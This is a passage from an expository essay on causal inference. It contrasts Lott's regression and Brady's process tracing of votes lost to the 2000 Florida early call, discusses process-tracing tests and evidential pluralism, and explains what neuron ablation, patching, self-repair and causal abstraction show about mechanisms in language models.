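Reviewers still disagree about the evidence from outside the laboratory. *Evidence of Face Masks and Masking Policies for the Prevention of SARS-CoV-2*, a systematic review from October 2025, describes it as "limited and mixed", but treats masks as well proven in controlled settings. Greenhalgh, Williamson and their colleagues are working on the fuller review set out in their protocol. They plan to calculate how confident we should be that masks and mandates work, and how large the effects are. Because there are hundreds of studies, they intend to select the most robust and influential of each kind, which will give them more discretion than Cochrane's rule gave Jefferson and colleagues.

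## Lost votes in Florida in 2000, estimated by comparison and by tracing

Researchers can't rerun an election to measure the effect of one event, but they can compare places the event reached with places it didn't, or work out step by step what it could have done. Two researchers used these methods to estimate how many votes George W. Bush lost in the presidential election of November 2000 because television networks mistakenly announced that Al Gore had won Florida. The economist John Lott compared counties and concluded that Bush lost about 10,000 votes. The political scientist Henry Brady reconstructed the evening and concluded that the loss was probably a few dozen votes.

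Polls in most of Florida closed at 7 p.m. Eastern Time. Ten counties in the western Panhandle, a conservative strip along the Gulf coast, are wholly or partly in the Central time zone, where voting went on for another hour. FAIR, a media watchdog, reports that NBC called Florida for Gore at 7:49, eleven minutes before the last polls closed. CNN, Fox and CBS followed, and ABC made the call at 8:02. The networks later withdrew the call, and Bush won Florida by 537 votes, which gave him the presidency.

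### Lott's comparison

Lott's newspaper article *Gore might lose a second round* (2000), published a week after the election, compared Republican votes in Florida's counties from 1988 to 2000. He found that the Republican vote in the western Panhandle had dropped 4% more than the rest of the vote. About 379,000 people had voted there, over 65% of them for Bush, so 4% of his vote comes to roughly 10,000 votes, or 1,000 per county. Lott called this a conservative estimate.

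Lott allowed for the usual differences between counties and for changes from one election to the next. In outline, a regression of this kind is

R = (county's usual level) + (year's general shift) + δD + error,

where R is the Republican voting rate in one county in one election, and D is 1 for the Panhandle counties in 2000 and 0 otherwise. The estimate of δ is whatever was unusual about the Panhandle that year.

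Suppose that 30% of adults in a Panhandle county normally vote Republican and 20% in a county farther south. In 2000 the figures rise to 31% and 23%. The Panhandle county gained two points less than the southern one, so δ is −2, and the regression shows a loss in the Panhandle county even though Republican turnout there went up. The result would be the same whether the early call kept some people at home or the Republicans had campaigned harder in the south. The other nine counties do little to distinguish these explanations, because they are neighbours that went through the same campaign and watched the same news that evening.

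Beck (2005), in *Is causal-process observation an oxymoron*, calls the regression "about as atheoretical as a regression could be", since its only variables are the county and the year. He thinks Gore's supporters had raised turnout in Democratic areas, which made the Panhandle's turnout look low by comparison. This would explain a shortfall in total turnout better than it would explain one among Republicans alone. Lott (2005), in *The impact of early media election calls on Republican voting rates*, used data going back to 1976 in a later version of the regression and again found a large and unusual drop in Republican voting in the Panhandle, with little change among other voters. The drop may well have been real, but the regression can't show that the early call caused it.

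### Brady's reconstruction

The call could have influenced only people who had not yet voted, so Brady started with those who would have arrived in the last ten minutes. Earlier studies had found that people vote at a fairly even rate through the day. Florida's polls are open for twelve hours, or 72 ten-minute periods, and Brady put the number of voters in the last period at just over 4,200. This implies about 300,000 in-person voters, fewer than Lott's total of 379,000, presumably because Brady left out absentee ballots.

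That number is enough to refute Lott's estimate of 10,000 lost votes. Even if all 4,200 had supported Bush, heard the call and gone home, he would have lost fewer than half that many.

The true loss must have been far smaller, because a vote was lost only if a Bush supporter who had not yet voted was following the news, heard that Gore had won, and gave up on voting because of it. Brady used earlier research on the media and turnout to estimate how many people met all these conditions. Collier, Brady and Seawright, in *Sources of Leverage in Causal Inference*, give his results as a maximum of 224 lost votes and a likely loss of a few dozen.

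The numbers in the table shrink quickly. Only the first figure comes from Brady. The share of Bush supporters roughly matches the Panhandle's vote, and the last two shares are invented.

| Condition | Share who meet it | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Would have voted in the last ten minutes | | 4,200 |
| Supported Bush | Two-thirds | 2,800 |
| Heard the call in time | 20% | 560 |
| Stayed away because of it | 10% | 56 |

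Given these shares, Bush could have lost 10,000 votes to the call only if 750,000 people had been due to vote in the last ten minutes, about twice as many as voted in the Panhandle altogether. He would have lost 224 votes, Brady's maximum, if 40% of his supporters who heard the call had given up on voting. The call would also have discouraged some of Gore's supporters. If it discouraged the same share of each side, Bush's net loss would have been half as large.

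Brady's weakest assumption is probably that voters arrive evenly through the day, since many people vote after work. But Lott's estimate would still require an enormous late rush. If 20% of the people waiting to vote had heard the call, and everyone who heard it had given up, about 75,000 people would have had to be waiting.

### A second thing the networks got wrong

The reconstruction covers only one path from the networks to the voters. According to a post on Econlib, an economics site, every major network except Fox also announced at 7 p.m. Eastern that Florida's polls had closed, although the Panhandle still had an hour of voting left. If people believed this, the number of voters at risk was about six times larger, or 25,000. Brady's ceiling of 224 doesn't apply to this mistake, just as a trial that counted only extra heartbeats couldn't have shown everything the heart-rhythm drugs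 did.

Some of the larger estimates seem to depend on that extra hour. Testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee put the number of people who failed to vote at 19,133, assuming that more than 50 were missing in the last hour at each of 361 polling places. On that assumption, Bush lost 12,761 votes. But if people vote evenly through the day, three-quarters of those due in the last hour would have had to stay away to reach that total. Gore would also have lost more than 6,000 votes, so Bush's net loss would have been about half of the 12,761.

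Lott's 2005 paper finds that the false report about closing times fits the data less well than the early call does. A report that the polls had closed should have discouraged everybody, but the drop was almost entirely among Republicans. This is a reasonable argument, but the early call has a problem too. It might have discouraged one side more than the other, but it came too late to affect 10,000 people, whereas the false report reached enough people to account for a large loss. Something else about the Panhandle in 2000 probably explains most of the drop.

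### Process tracing and its four tests

Political scientists call Brady's method *process tracing*. *Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, usually in chronological order, to evaluate hypotheses. For example, a historian studying why a government went to war can work out what evidence to expect in the minutes, letters and troop movements if each explanation were true, and then look for it.

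In 1997 the political scientist Stephen Van Evera named four tests that a piece of evidence can provide. They differ in how likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, and how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. The ratio of these two probabilities is the *likelihood ratio*. Bayes' rule says how far the evidence should move us:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × P(evidence | hypothesis true) / P(evidence | hypothesis false).

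The table gives each test typical probabilities, chosen for illustration, and starts from even odds.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the hypothesis is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the hypothesis if we find it | Probability if we don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |
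| Doubly decisive | 95% | 2% | 98% | 5% |

A true hypothesis almost always passes a hoop test, so failing one is very damaging, but plenty of false hypotheses pass too. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, but failing one barely weakens it. Someone found holding a recently fired gun beside a body is probably the killer, but most killers aren't found like that, so the lack of a gun hardly clears a suspect. With a doubly decisive test, passing strongly supports the hypothesis and failing is very damaging, but BetterEvaluation, a site for people who evaluate programmes, notes that such evidence is rarely available. Straw-in-the-wind tests shift the odds only slightly, whether the hypothesis passes or fails.

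Brady, Collier and Seawright (2006), in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology*, take some of their examples from natural science. In the 1970s the geologist Walter Alvarez noticed a thin layer of clay in Italian rocks from the time when the dinosaurs died out. It contained 90 times as much iridium as the earth's crust does. A nearby exploding star could have deposited the iridium, but it would also have left plutonium-244, and researchers found none, so that hypothesis failed a hoop test. An asteroid could also have brought the iridium. The clay contained shocked quartz, which is closer to smoking-gun evidence for an asteroid because it forms under the kind of pressure that an impact produces.

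Brady's count of late voters is a hoop test for Lott's claim. If Bush lost 10,000 votes because of the call, at least 10,000 people must have been due to vote after it. Suppose that, given Lott's regression, we thought his claim was 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1. The chance that studies of voting times would put the number of late voters below 10,000 is perhaps 2% if the claim is true, since the studies would have to be badly wrong, and perhaps 80% if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.8, or 1/40, so the new odds are 4 × 1/40, or 1 to 10, and the probability of Lott's claim falls from 80% to 9%.

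The same evidence can be a strong test of one claim and a weak test of another. If footage showed people leaving a queue in Pensacola as someone read out the news from a radio, it would be strong evidence that the call lost Bush some votes but almost no evidence that it lost him 10,000.

The second probability in the ratio also depends on the rival explanations, because "the hypothesis is false" covers all of them and each may make the evidence more or less likely. Rivals can also be true together. The *2019 Addendum* (2019) to Collier's work on the method describes a classification by the political scientist Sherry Zaks, in which rival explanations may exclude each other, operate separately, work jointly or include one another. The early call and the false closing report could both have kept people at home, so evidence for one need not be evidence against the other. A researcher who treats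 them as mutually exclusive will make the update too large.

### Whether tracing is a separate kind of evidence

Brady and his co-authors distinguish *data-set observations*, the rows of a table in which each case has a score on every variable, from *causal-process observations*, pieces of information about context or mechanism. They count Brady's evidence as causal-process observations. Beck thinks the distinction adds nothing here. Brady relied on surveys about when people vote and how much news they follow, which are ordinary quantitative research, and on the common-sense point that a broadcast can't affect someone who has already voted. Beck thinks Lott's mistake was neglecting theory.

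A survey of voting times is mechanistic evidence because it bears on one step between the broadcast and the lost vote, even though Beck is right that the data were ordinary. Adding more rows to Lott's table would not have supplied this evidence, or shown that the call came ten minutes before the polls closed.

Beck also asks what it could mean to observe a causal process. Brady and colleagues reply that nobody observes causation directly, in a regression or anywhere else, and that readers who dislike the label can say "causal-process information". That answers the objection to the name, but Beck's doubts about testimony are harder to dismiss. Brady suggested interviewing Panhandle election officials as a next step, and Beck points out that these officials may have read Lott's article and may belong to a political party.

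The same problem affects a well-known study in which Nina Tannenwald argues that a moral taboo helped to stop the United States from using nuclear weapons after 1945. Much of her evidence is what officials said. According to Beck, policymakers' stories about their decisions are interesting but don't reveal the causes of those decisions. The likelihood ratio helps to sort these statements. Officials who want to look principled may invoke a taboo whether or not it influenced them, so the ratio for such remarks is close to 1. Collier points to officials who opposed the taboo and complained about it. They had much less reason to invent it, so their complaints are better evidence that it existed. The complaints don't settle whether the taboo was decisive, since a president might also have held back for military reasons.

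### Beach's objection to combining the two

Lott and Brady both tried to estimate the number of votes lost in one place on one evening. More often, researchers compare many cases and then trace a few of them. Susan Stokes studied 38 Latin American presidents, some of whom campaigned against free-market reforms and then adopted them soon after taking office. She compared all 38 and traced the decisions of three. One was Alberto Fujimori of Peru, who met various leaders after his election and was convinced by their economic arguments.

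The political scientist Derek Beach doubts that comparison and tracing can support each other in such a study. He makes this argument in several works, including *The Great Divides* (2020), written with Jonas Gejl Kaas. A comparison across cases gives an average effect, while tracing shows how a cause worked in one case. Moving between the two is easy when the cases are all alike, but social cases usually aren't. A cause may work through one mechanism in Peru and another in Argentina, do nothing in Venezuela and have the opposite effect somewhere else. The average may then describe no actual country, and what happened to Fujimori may not have happened to anyone else. Beach concludes that researchers should trace cases individually and generalise, cautiously, only to cases they have good reason to think are similar.

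Beck thinks social science should look for general laws, so whom Fujimori talked to matters to him only as an instance of some wider pattern.

Beach's premise is correct, and medicine has the same difficulty, since an average can hide opposite effects on different patients. But averages and single cases can still bear on each other. In *Mixing Methods* (2015), the political scientists Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs showed how to connect them, using a model that assumes cases differ.

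Their model sorts cases into four types, according to what would happen with the cause and without it. Suppose a party picks 100 towns at random for a door-to-door campaign and compares them with 100 others. It wins 60 of the towns where it campaigned and 40 of the others. The party would win some towns only if it campaigned, some only if it didn't, some either way, and some not at all. The average effect is a gain of 20 towns per hundred. But the campaign could have gained the party as few as 20 towns while losing it none, or as many as 60 while losing it 40.

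Tracing can narrow this down. After the election, researchers visit the 60 towns that the party won after campaigning and look for a trace, such as late deciders who can describe the conversation that changed their minds. Suppose they would find one in 80% of the towns won because of the campaign and in 10% of those the party would have won anyway. If they find one in 27 of the 60 towns, the campaign must have won 30 and the party would have won the other 30 anyway, since 80% of 30 plus 10% of 30 is 27.

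| Type of town | Number per 100 |
|---|---|
| Party wins only with a campaign | 30 |
| Party wins either way | 30 |
| Party wins only without a campaign | 10 |
| Party never wins | 30 |

The third row follows from the comparison. Without a campaign the party won 40 towns, and only 30 of those can be towns it would also win with one. So the campaign lost the party the other 10 by putting off voters, which neither the comparison nor the tracing could have shown alone. If researchers found the trace in a particular town, the probability that the campaign won that town for the party is 24 in 27, or 89%.

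But the result depends heavily on the 80% and the 10%. If campaigns sometimes win a town by a route that leaves no such trace, such as encouraging local activists, the 80% might be 60% instead. The same 27 traces would then mean that the campaign had won 42 towns and lost 22. To find out which figure is right, researchers need to know how the campaign works in different kinds of towns, and Beach thinks they usually lack this sort of knowledge. His argument is a good reason to be careful with these models, especially when nobody has checked how often a trace appears, but not a reason to think that the two kinds of evidence can't be combined.

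In *Multi-Method Social Science* (2016), Jason Seawright, one of Brady's co-authors, proposes a less demanding combination, in which researchers use one method to reach their conclusion and the other to test the assumptions behind it. A case study can check whether a variable measures what it should, whether the researchers overlooked a confounder, or whether the supposed mechanism could have operated. The case need not be typical. A single county where Republicans had stopped campaigning in October would have been a reason to doubt Lott's regression, even if the other nine counties were different.

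### Counterfactuals in tracing

Beach's argument also assumes that tracing shows something other than what difference a cause made. On his view, researchers follow the activities that carry influence from cause to effect, and don't need to ask what would have happened without the cause. In practice, tracing seems to rely on counterfactuals a good deal, though whether "cause" has a separate meaning for each method is a larger question.

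Brady's reconstruction depends on a counterfactual, because a lost vote is one that somebody would have cast if the networks had waited to call the state. Each condition in his chain limits how many such people there could have been. He didn't trace any individual voter from hearing the call to staying home. Even someone who heard the call and then stayed home might have done so because the car wouldn't start. To rule this out, a researcher has to judge whether the person would have voted without the call.

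Rosa Runhardt, a philosopher of social science, argued in 2015 that process tracers should provide this sort of evidence for each link in a mechanism by asking whether changing one step would have changed the next. This standard is hard to meet in historical research because nobody can go back and change the step. Historians can sometimes find a close substitute, such as an earlier meeting of the same cabinet at which one argument was missing. Without one, a detailed narrative may show only that one thing happened after another.

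If tracing rests on many small claims about differences, the gap Beach describes is narrower than it looks. A comparison estimates the difference a cause makes over a whole chain, averaged across cases, while tracing estimates the difference at each link in one case. Beach could still say that the answers vary from case to case, but that would be a problem of too little information, which more cases and better traces can reduce.

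### The Russo–Williamson thesis in social science

Yafeng Shan and Jon Williamson extended Evidential Pluralism to the social sciences in *Applying Evidential Pluralism to the Social Sciences* (2021). They argue that it can guide evidence-based policy, explain how evidence supports claims in more theoretical research, and philosophically justify mixed-methods research, which combines surveys with interviews and case studies.

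The Florida case fits the theory well. Lott had a correlation, and his proposed mechanism was plausible, since some people probably did hear the call and stay at home. But the thesis requires a mechanism that can *account for* the correlation, and voters discouraged over ten minutes can't account for 10,000 missing votes. To catch this, a reviewer would have needed to ask how large an effect the mechanism could produce, as well as whether some mechanism might link the call to lower turnout.

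Claveau (2012), in *The Russo-Williamson Theses in the social sciences*, reaches a less favourable conclusion from research on unemployment. Economists have long studied how a country's institutions affect its unemployment rate. They can compare countries, which gives difference-making evidence about the national rate, or study how workers and employers respond, which gives evidence about the mechanism. Claveau examined three causal claims from this research and found that economists drew extensively on both kinds of evidence, but that one claim was established with only mechanistic evidence. He concludes that the Russo-Williamson thesis, read as requiring both kinds, is false. In his view, researchers combine the two because varied evidence is better than evidence of one kind.

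Virginia Ghiara defends the thesis in *Taking the Russo-Williamson Thesis Seriously in the Social Sciences* (2022). She treats it as a requirement about what researchers must establish, not about which studies they use. Claveau's case is then not automatically a counterexample, because studies of how workers and employers behave might establish both the correlation and the mechanism. If employers hire fewer people whenever dismissing them becomes more expensive, and nothing offsets this, economists can infer without comparing countries that making dismissal more expensive will reduce national employment.

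This reply resembles Williamson's answer to Howick that excellent trials could establish that a mechanism existed, except that here excellent knowledge of mechanisms would establish a correlation. This inference is riskier than Williamson's because of masking, which is why Wilde and Parkkinen rejected it for cancer.

In an experiment that Bruno Crépon and colleagues published in 2013, young French job seekers who received intensive help were more likely to have a stable job eight months later than those who did not. The researchers also randomly varied the share of job seekers who got help in each area, and found that some of the gain came at the expense of people who got no help, especially where jobs were scarce. An economist who knew only how the help affected its recipients would have overestimated its effect on total employment.

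So Ghiara's reading protects the thesis from Claveau's example only if the economists had good grounds for excluding such offsetting effects. If they didn't, a defender of the thesis should say they accepted the claim too early. If they did, the thesis permits a claim about national unemployment without any comparison of national rates, and its defenders disagree with Claveau mostly about what to call the evidence. Crépon and colleagues' design suggests a more practical approach for policies that governments can introduce area by area, since it tests the mechanism and the overall effect in the same experiment.

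## What changing neurons inside a language model shows

Economists can introduce a policy in some areas and not others, but they can't change one step in an employer's reasoning and keep everything else the same. Researchers can do the equivalent with a neural network by changing any value inside it, running it again on the same input and comparing the two outputs.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It calculates in stages called *layers*. Each layer contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron produces one number, its *activation*, and uses it to add to a running total that later layers use. Layers also contain *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier words. From the final total, the model calculates a score, called a *logit*, for every possible next word. It assigns higher probabilities to words with higher logits.

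Researchers test a neuron or head by replacing its output.

| Intervention | What replaces the usual value |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero |
| Mean ablation | The average over many other inputs |
| Resampling | The value from some other input |
| Patching | The value from an input chosen for the purpose |

Researchers use the results of changing neurons to look for a *circuit*, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. This research is called mechanistic interpretability. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the field partly by its aim of producing causal-mechanistic explanations that evidence could refute. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field aims for the same kind of mechanistic explanation as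 biology.

### Scar and Simba

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata that the interpretability company Goodfire published in October 2026, argues that most neurons in modern language models have one main job. One demonstration used Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B and a riddle about *The Lion King*. Solving the riddle takes two steps, identifying the hero, Simba, and then the villain, Scar. The model normally answers "Scar". Goodfire found 18 neurons that seemed to contribute to this answer and removed them. The model then answered "Simba" and gave "Scar" a probability of 0.24. When Goodfire instead removed 18 random neurons from the same layers, the probability of "Scar" was 0.91.

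Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, calls this a genuine causal experiment with an appropriate control. The control, which used random neurons, shows that the answer didn't change just because the model had lost 18 neurons. But the experiment doesn't show whether all 18 were necessary, or whether a different group would have had the same effect. Goodfire also doesn't explain in its account how it chose the size of the group or what value it gave the removed neurons.

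Yavuz studied these questions with smaller models and groups of neurons that he selected himself. He did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons, so his results can't confirm or refute that demonstration. He used groups of 12 so that he could test every subset (2¹² = 4,096).

### A group that looked specific and wasn't

His first study gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as Paris and Stockholm. He measured the *margin*, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The separate effects of the 12 selected neurons added up to almost exactly their combined effect. Zeroing them also reduced the margin on reworded questions, and cut it by 24% on ten new questions.

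Setting these neurons to zero doesn't show that they store facts about capitals. When Yavuz instead replaced their activations with the values they took on other capital questions, the margin hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question. Their median size was 2.53, and they typically differed from their own average by only 0.12. Setting such a neuron to zero therefore changes its activation about 21 times as much as swapping in its value from another question.

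The neurons resemble a radio's power cable. Unplugging the cable silences the news and removing a few random screws doesn't, even though the cable doesn't carry the news. Zero ablation showed that the answers depended on a nearly constant signal, but only resampling showed that the signal contained nothing specific to the question, at least for the questions Yavuz tried.

The two results are compatible because they describe the neuron's effect relative to different alternatives. One alternative is setting the neuron to zero, and the other is giving it its value for Stockholm. A neuron's effect, like aspirin's, is defined only relative to a stated alternative.

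### Several groups that each change the answer

Yavuz's second study used two-step questions like Goodfire's. One asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, so the first step gives France and the second gives Paris. He wrote 20 questions and tested three models on the ones they could answer. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and patched in the values they had when the model was asked only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of *The Lion King*?" He counted the answer as flipped if the model now preferred the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" or "France".

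| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest group that flipped the answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Same, for the *Lion King* question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions where separate groups each flipped the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |

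The full group was rarely necessary. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answers it flipped, Yavuz also found two smaller groups, with no neurons in common, that could each flip the answer alone.

Such groups were more common when the model had been less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions where the margin started below 4, but only 4 of the 13 where it started higher. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern needs testing on new data, but arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose patching each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin starts at 3.5, any four neurons will flip the answer, and the 12 can be divided into three groups of four. If it starts at 7.5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must share at least four.

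Two groups of neurons that can each flip an answer may therefore be parts of one mechanism, both contributing to the same sum, just as many different sets of voters could have supplied a candidate's majority. Yavuz's measurements fit this explanation fairly well, because the effect of a subset was usually close to 80% of the sum of its neurons' separate effects.

Yavuz identified the separate groups from the logits and didn't check them by having the model write out its answers. For the *Lion King* question, he did run this check on four groups of four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B. All four groups produced "Simba", but they had two neurons in common.

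Unlike the neurons in the first study, these seem to be tied to particular questions. Patching the full group reduced the margin by 152 to 189%, depending on the model. A reduction of more than 100% flips the answer. Patching the same neurons on other two-step questions reduced the margin by only 9 to 18%. But part of the effect was general disruption. When Yavuz patched in values from an unrelated two-step question, the margin still fell by 85 to 92%, about half as much as with the matching values.

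These are small models, and Yavuz had at most 11 questions for each. He also selected neurons mainly for their individual effects, which could miss neurons that matter only in combination. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact numbers, is that researchers who show that a group of neurons has an effect should also try values from other inputs and report how small a group would have been enough.

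### Self-repair

An ablation can also make an important part look unimportant. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, completes a sentence in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. Certain attention heads copy the name "Mary" into the answer. When the researchers ablated those heads, other heads that had seemed to do little began copying the name. These other heads resemble Billy, who would have thrown his rock if Suzy hadn't. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating a whole attention layer similarly increased the effect of another layer.

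This is called *self-repair*. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two numbers. A head's *direct effect* is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct word. If no later part responded to the loss of the head, ablating it would lower the logit by exactly that amount. So

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

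Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2 when researchers ablate it. Self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Anyone who relied on the ablation would underestimate the head's direct effect by 60%.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, mostly in later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

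Not all of it comes from parts that take over a job. Before a model calculates its logits, it divides the running total by a measure of the total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so everything left in it counts for more. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

With an original logit of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Dividing by a smaller number is enough to repair 0.19 of the 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. They also found neurons that normally erase part of what a head has written, and erase less when the head is removed. They thought self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

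### Backups and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that there is one after all. In their view, the parts that seem to step in after an ablation, which they call *counterweights*, were already active and opposing the ablated part.

Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the margin in each of two networks. In the first, a backup component is idle until the neuron is removed and then adds 2, so the margin loses 5 and gains 2. In the second, another component subtracts 2 while the neuron is active, so removing the neuron eliminates both the 5 and the −2. The margin falls by 3 in both cases, so a single ablation can't distinguish the two networks.

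The second network is a case of masking, like the heart-rhythm drugs, because the neuron sets off two opposing effects. The ablation correctly measures the neuron's total effect, which is 3. It understates the neuron's role only if we want to know what the neuron itself contributes, which is 5.

To tell backups from counterweights, Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons gradually from their normal value towards the value they would take for the opposite kind of statement. A backup should do nothing until the signal has fallen far enough, and then switch on. A counterweight should respond in proportion from the start, so that its contribution to the verdict is a straight line,

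E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 when the core neuron has its normal value, −1 when it has the opposite value and 0 when it is halfway between them. "Own" is what the part contributes when λ is 0, and γ is negative for a counterweight. Of 81 later parts that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those were counterweights. The researchers fitted each line at three values of λ and used it to predict the part's contribution at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the part's range. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the John and Mary task also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

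The same scale shows why zero ablation can be hard to interpret. Setting the core neuron to a value v amounts to choosing

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where m is the midpoint between its values for a true statement and the matching false one, and Δ is its value for the opposite statement minus its value for this one. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 for the true statement and 3 for the false one, so m is 4. Setting it to zero gives λ = −4 for the true statement and λ = 4 for the false one. The intervention that was supposed to delete the signal has reversed and exaggerated it in one case and quadrupled it in the other. Setting the neuron to 4 would have removed the difference between them.

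This is good evidence against a simple switch in the parts that Ahmad and colleagues tested. It is weaker evidence about self-repair in general, because their main experiments covered one task and they chose parts with outputs related to words such as "true" and "false". Rushing and Nanda studied a much wider range of text, where other kinds of self-repair may be common.

### Testing parts together

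To prevent a suspected backup from masking a head's effect, researchers can ablate both together, like stopping Billy from throwing as well as Suzy. If removing either one alone changes little but removing both destroys the behaviour, each can compensate for the loss of the other.

In Goodfire's *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues removed neurons on a much larger scale. Each time they ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations. The model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Removing so many at once largely rules out that they were important but compensating for one another, though the remaining 7.8% could have compensated for some of the loss.

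Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get an individual fact wrong, although most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. Someone who ablated them one at a time might therefore conclude that none of them mattered to the model's answer.

Researchers can't test every combination of neurons in a large model. Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, but 300 have about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

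### How many mechanisms fit one small network

Even when researchers can test every combination of a network's parts, they may not find a unique mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, a logical function that gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every possible circuit. They tested each circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly.

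They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. A hypothetical neuron shows how this can happen.

| Inputs | Activation | Counting values above 0.4 as 1 | Counting values above 0.8 as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
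| 1 and 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. If the later neurons can also be interpreted to match, both accounts of the network remain possible.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations they found rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

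The number of circuits may exaggerate the disagreement. A circuit that works with or without some harmless extra connection counts as two, although hardly anyone would call these rival explanations. The conflicting interpretations are more troubling, because AND and OR are different steps. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in these experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account.

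A network may not need a single explanation when the descriptions are at different levels or serve different purposes. Williams and colleagues question whether a network has one true division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and ecosystems without asking which level is the real one, and researchers may likewise need one description of a network to control it and another to detect deception. But Méloux and colleagues kept the level and purpose fixed, so most of their explanations conflict. Someone who only wants to predict the network's output could use any of them, but they can't all be right about the steps that produce it.

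### Causal abstraction

*Causal abstraction* is a formal way to test whether a proposed mechanism matches a network. Researchers write the mechanism as a short algorithm and map each of its variables to a part of the network. They then make matching changes to the algorithm and the network, and check whether both give the same output.

Suppose we ask a language model who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. A natural algorithm for answering this first finds the main character and then finds who killed that character's father. To test whether certain neurons store the main character, we run the model on the same question about *Hamlet*, copy the activations of those neurons and patch them into the run on the *Lion King* question. In the algorithm, this replaces Simba with Hamlet, so the answer should change from Scar to Claudius. If the model also answers "Claudius",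 it has passed one test. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of questions. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of these tests in which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

Yavuz instead copied in values from a question whose answer was "Simba". If his neurons had stored only the main character, this would have replaced Simba with Simba, and the model should still have answered "Scar". Since it answered "Simba", the neurons probably affect what the model is about to say, rather than just storing the result of the first step. Yavuz doesn't claim that they encode only the intermediate answer. The meaning of a flipped answer depends on which answer each proposed mechanism would produce.

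A perfect score on this test is not proof. Méloux and colleagues tried two different algorithms on their XOR network and found 159 perfectly accurate ways to match them to the neurons, including some for each algorithm. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, therefore describe a match as necessary but not sufficient for showing that a network uses an algorithm. Researchers also have to think of the right algorithm before they can test it, and they have no systematic way to do that. Doctors had the same problem with the second effect of the heart-rhythm drugs.

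Méloux and colleagues suggest using more of the theory of causal abstraction. The usual test checks only the parts of the network that researchers have matched to the algorithm. The full theory also requires researchers to account for every state of the network and to give causal reasons for leaving anything out. This would exclude some rival explanations, but it is much more work, and nobody has shown that it would leave only one explanation.

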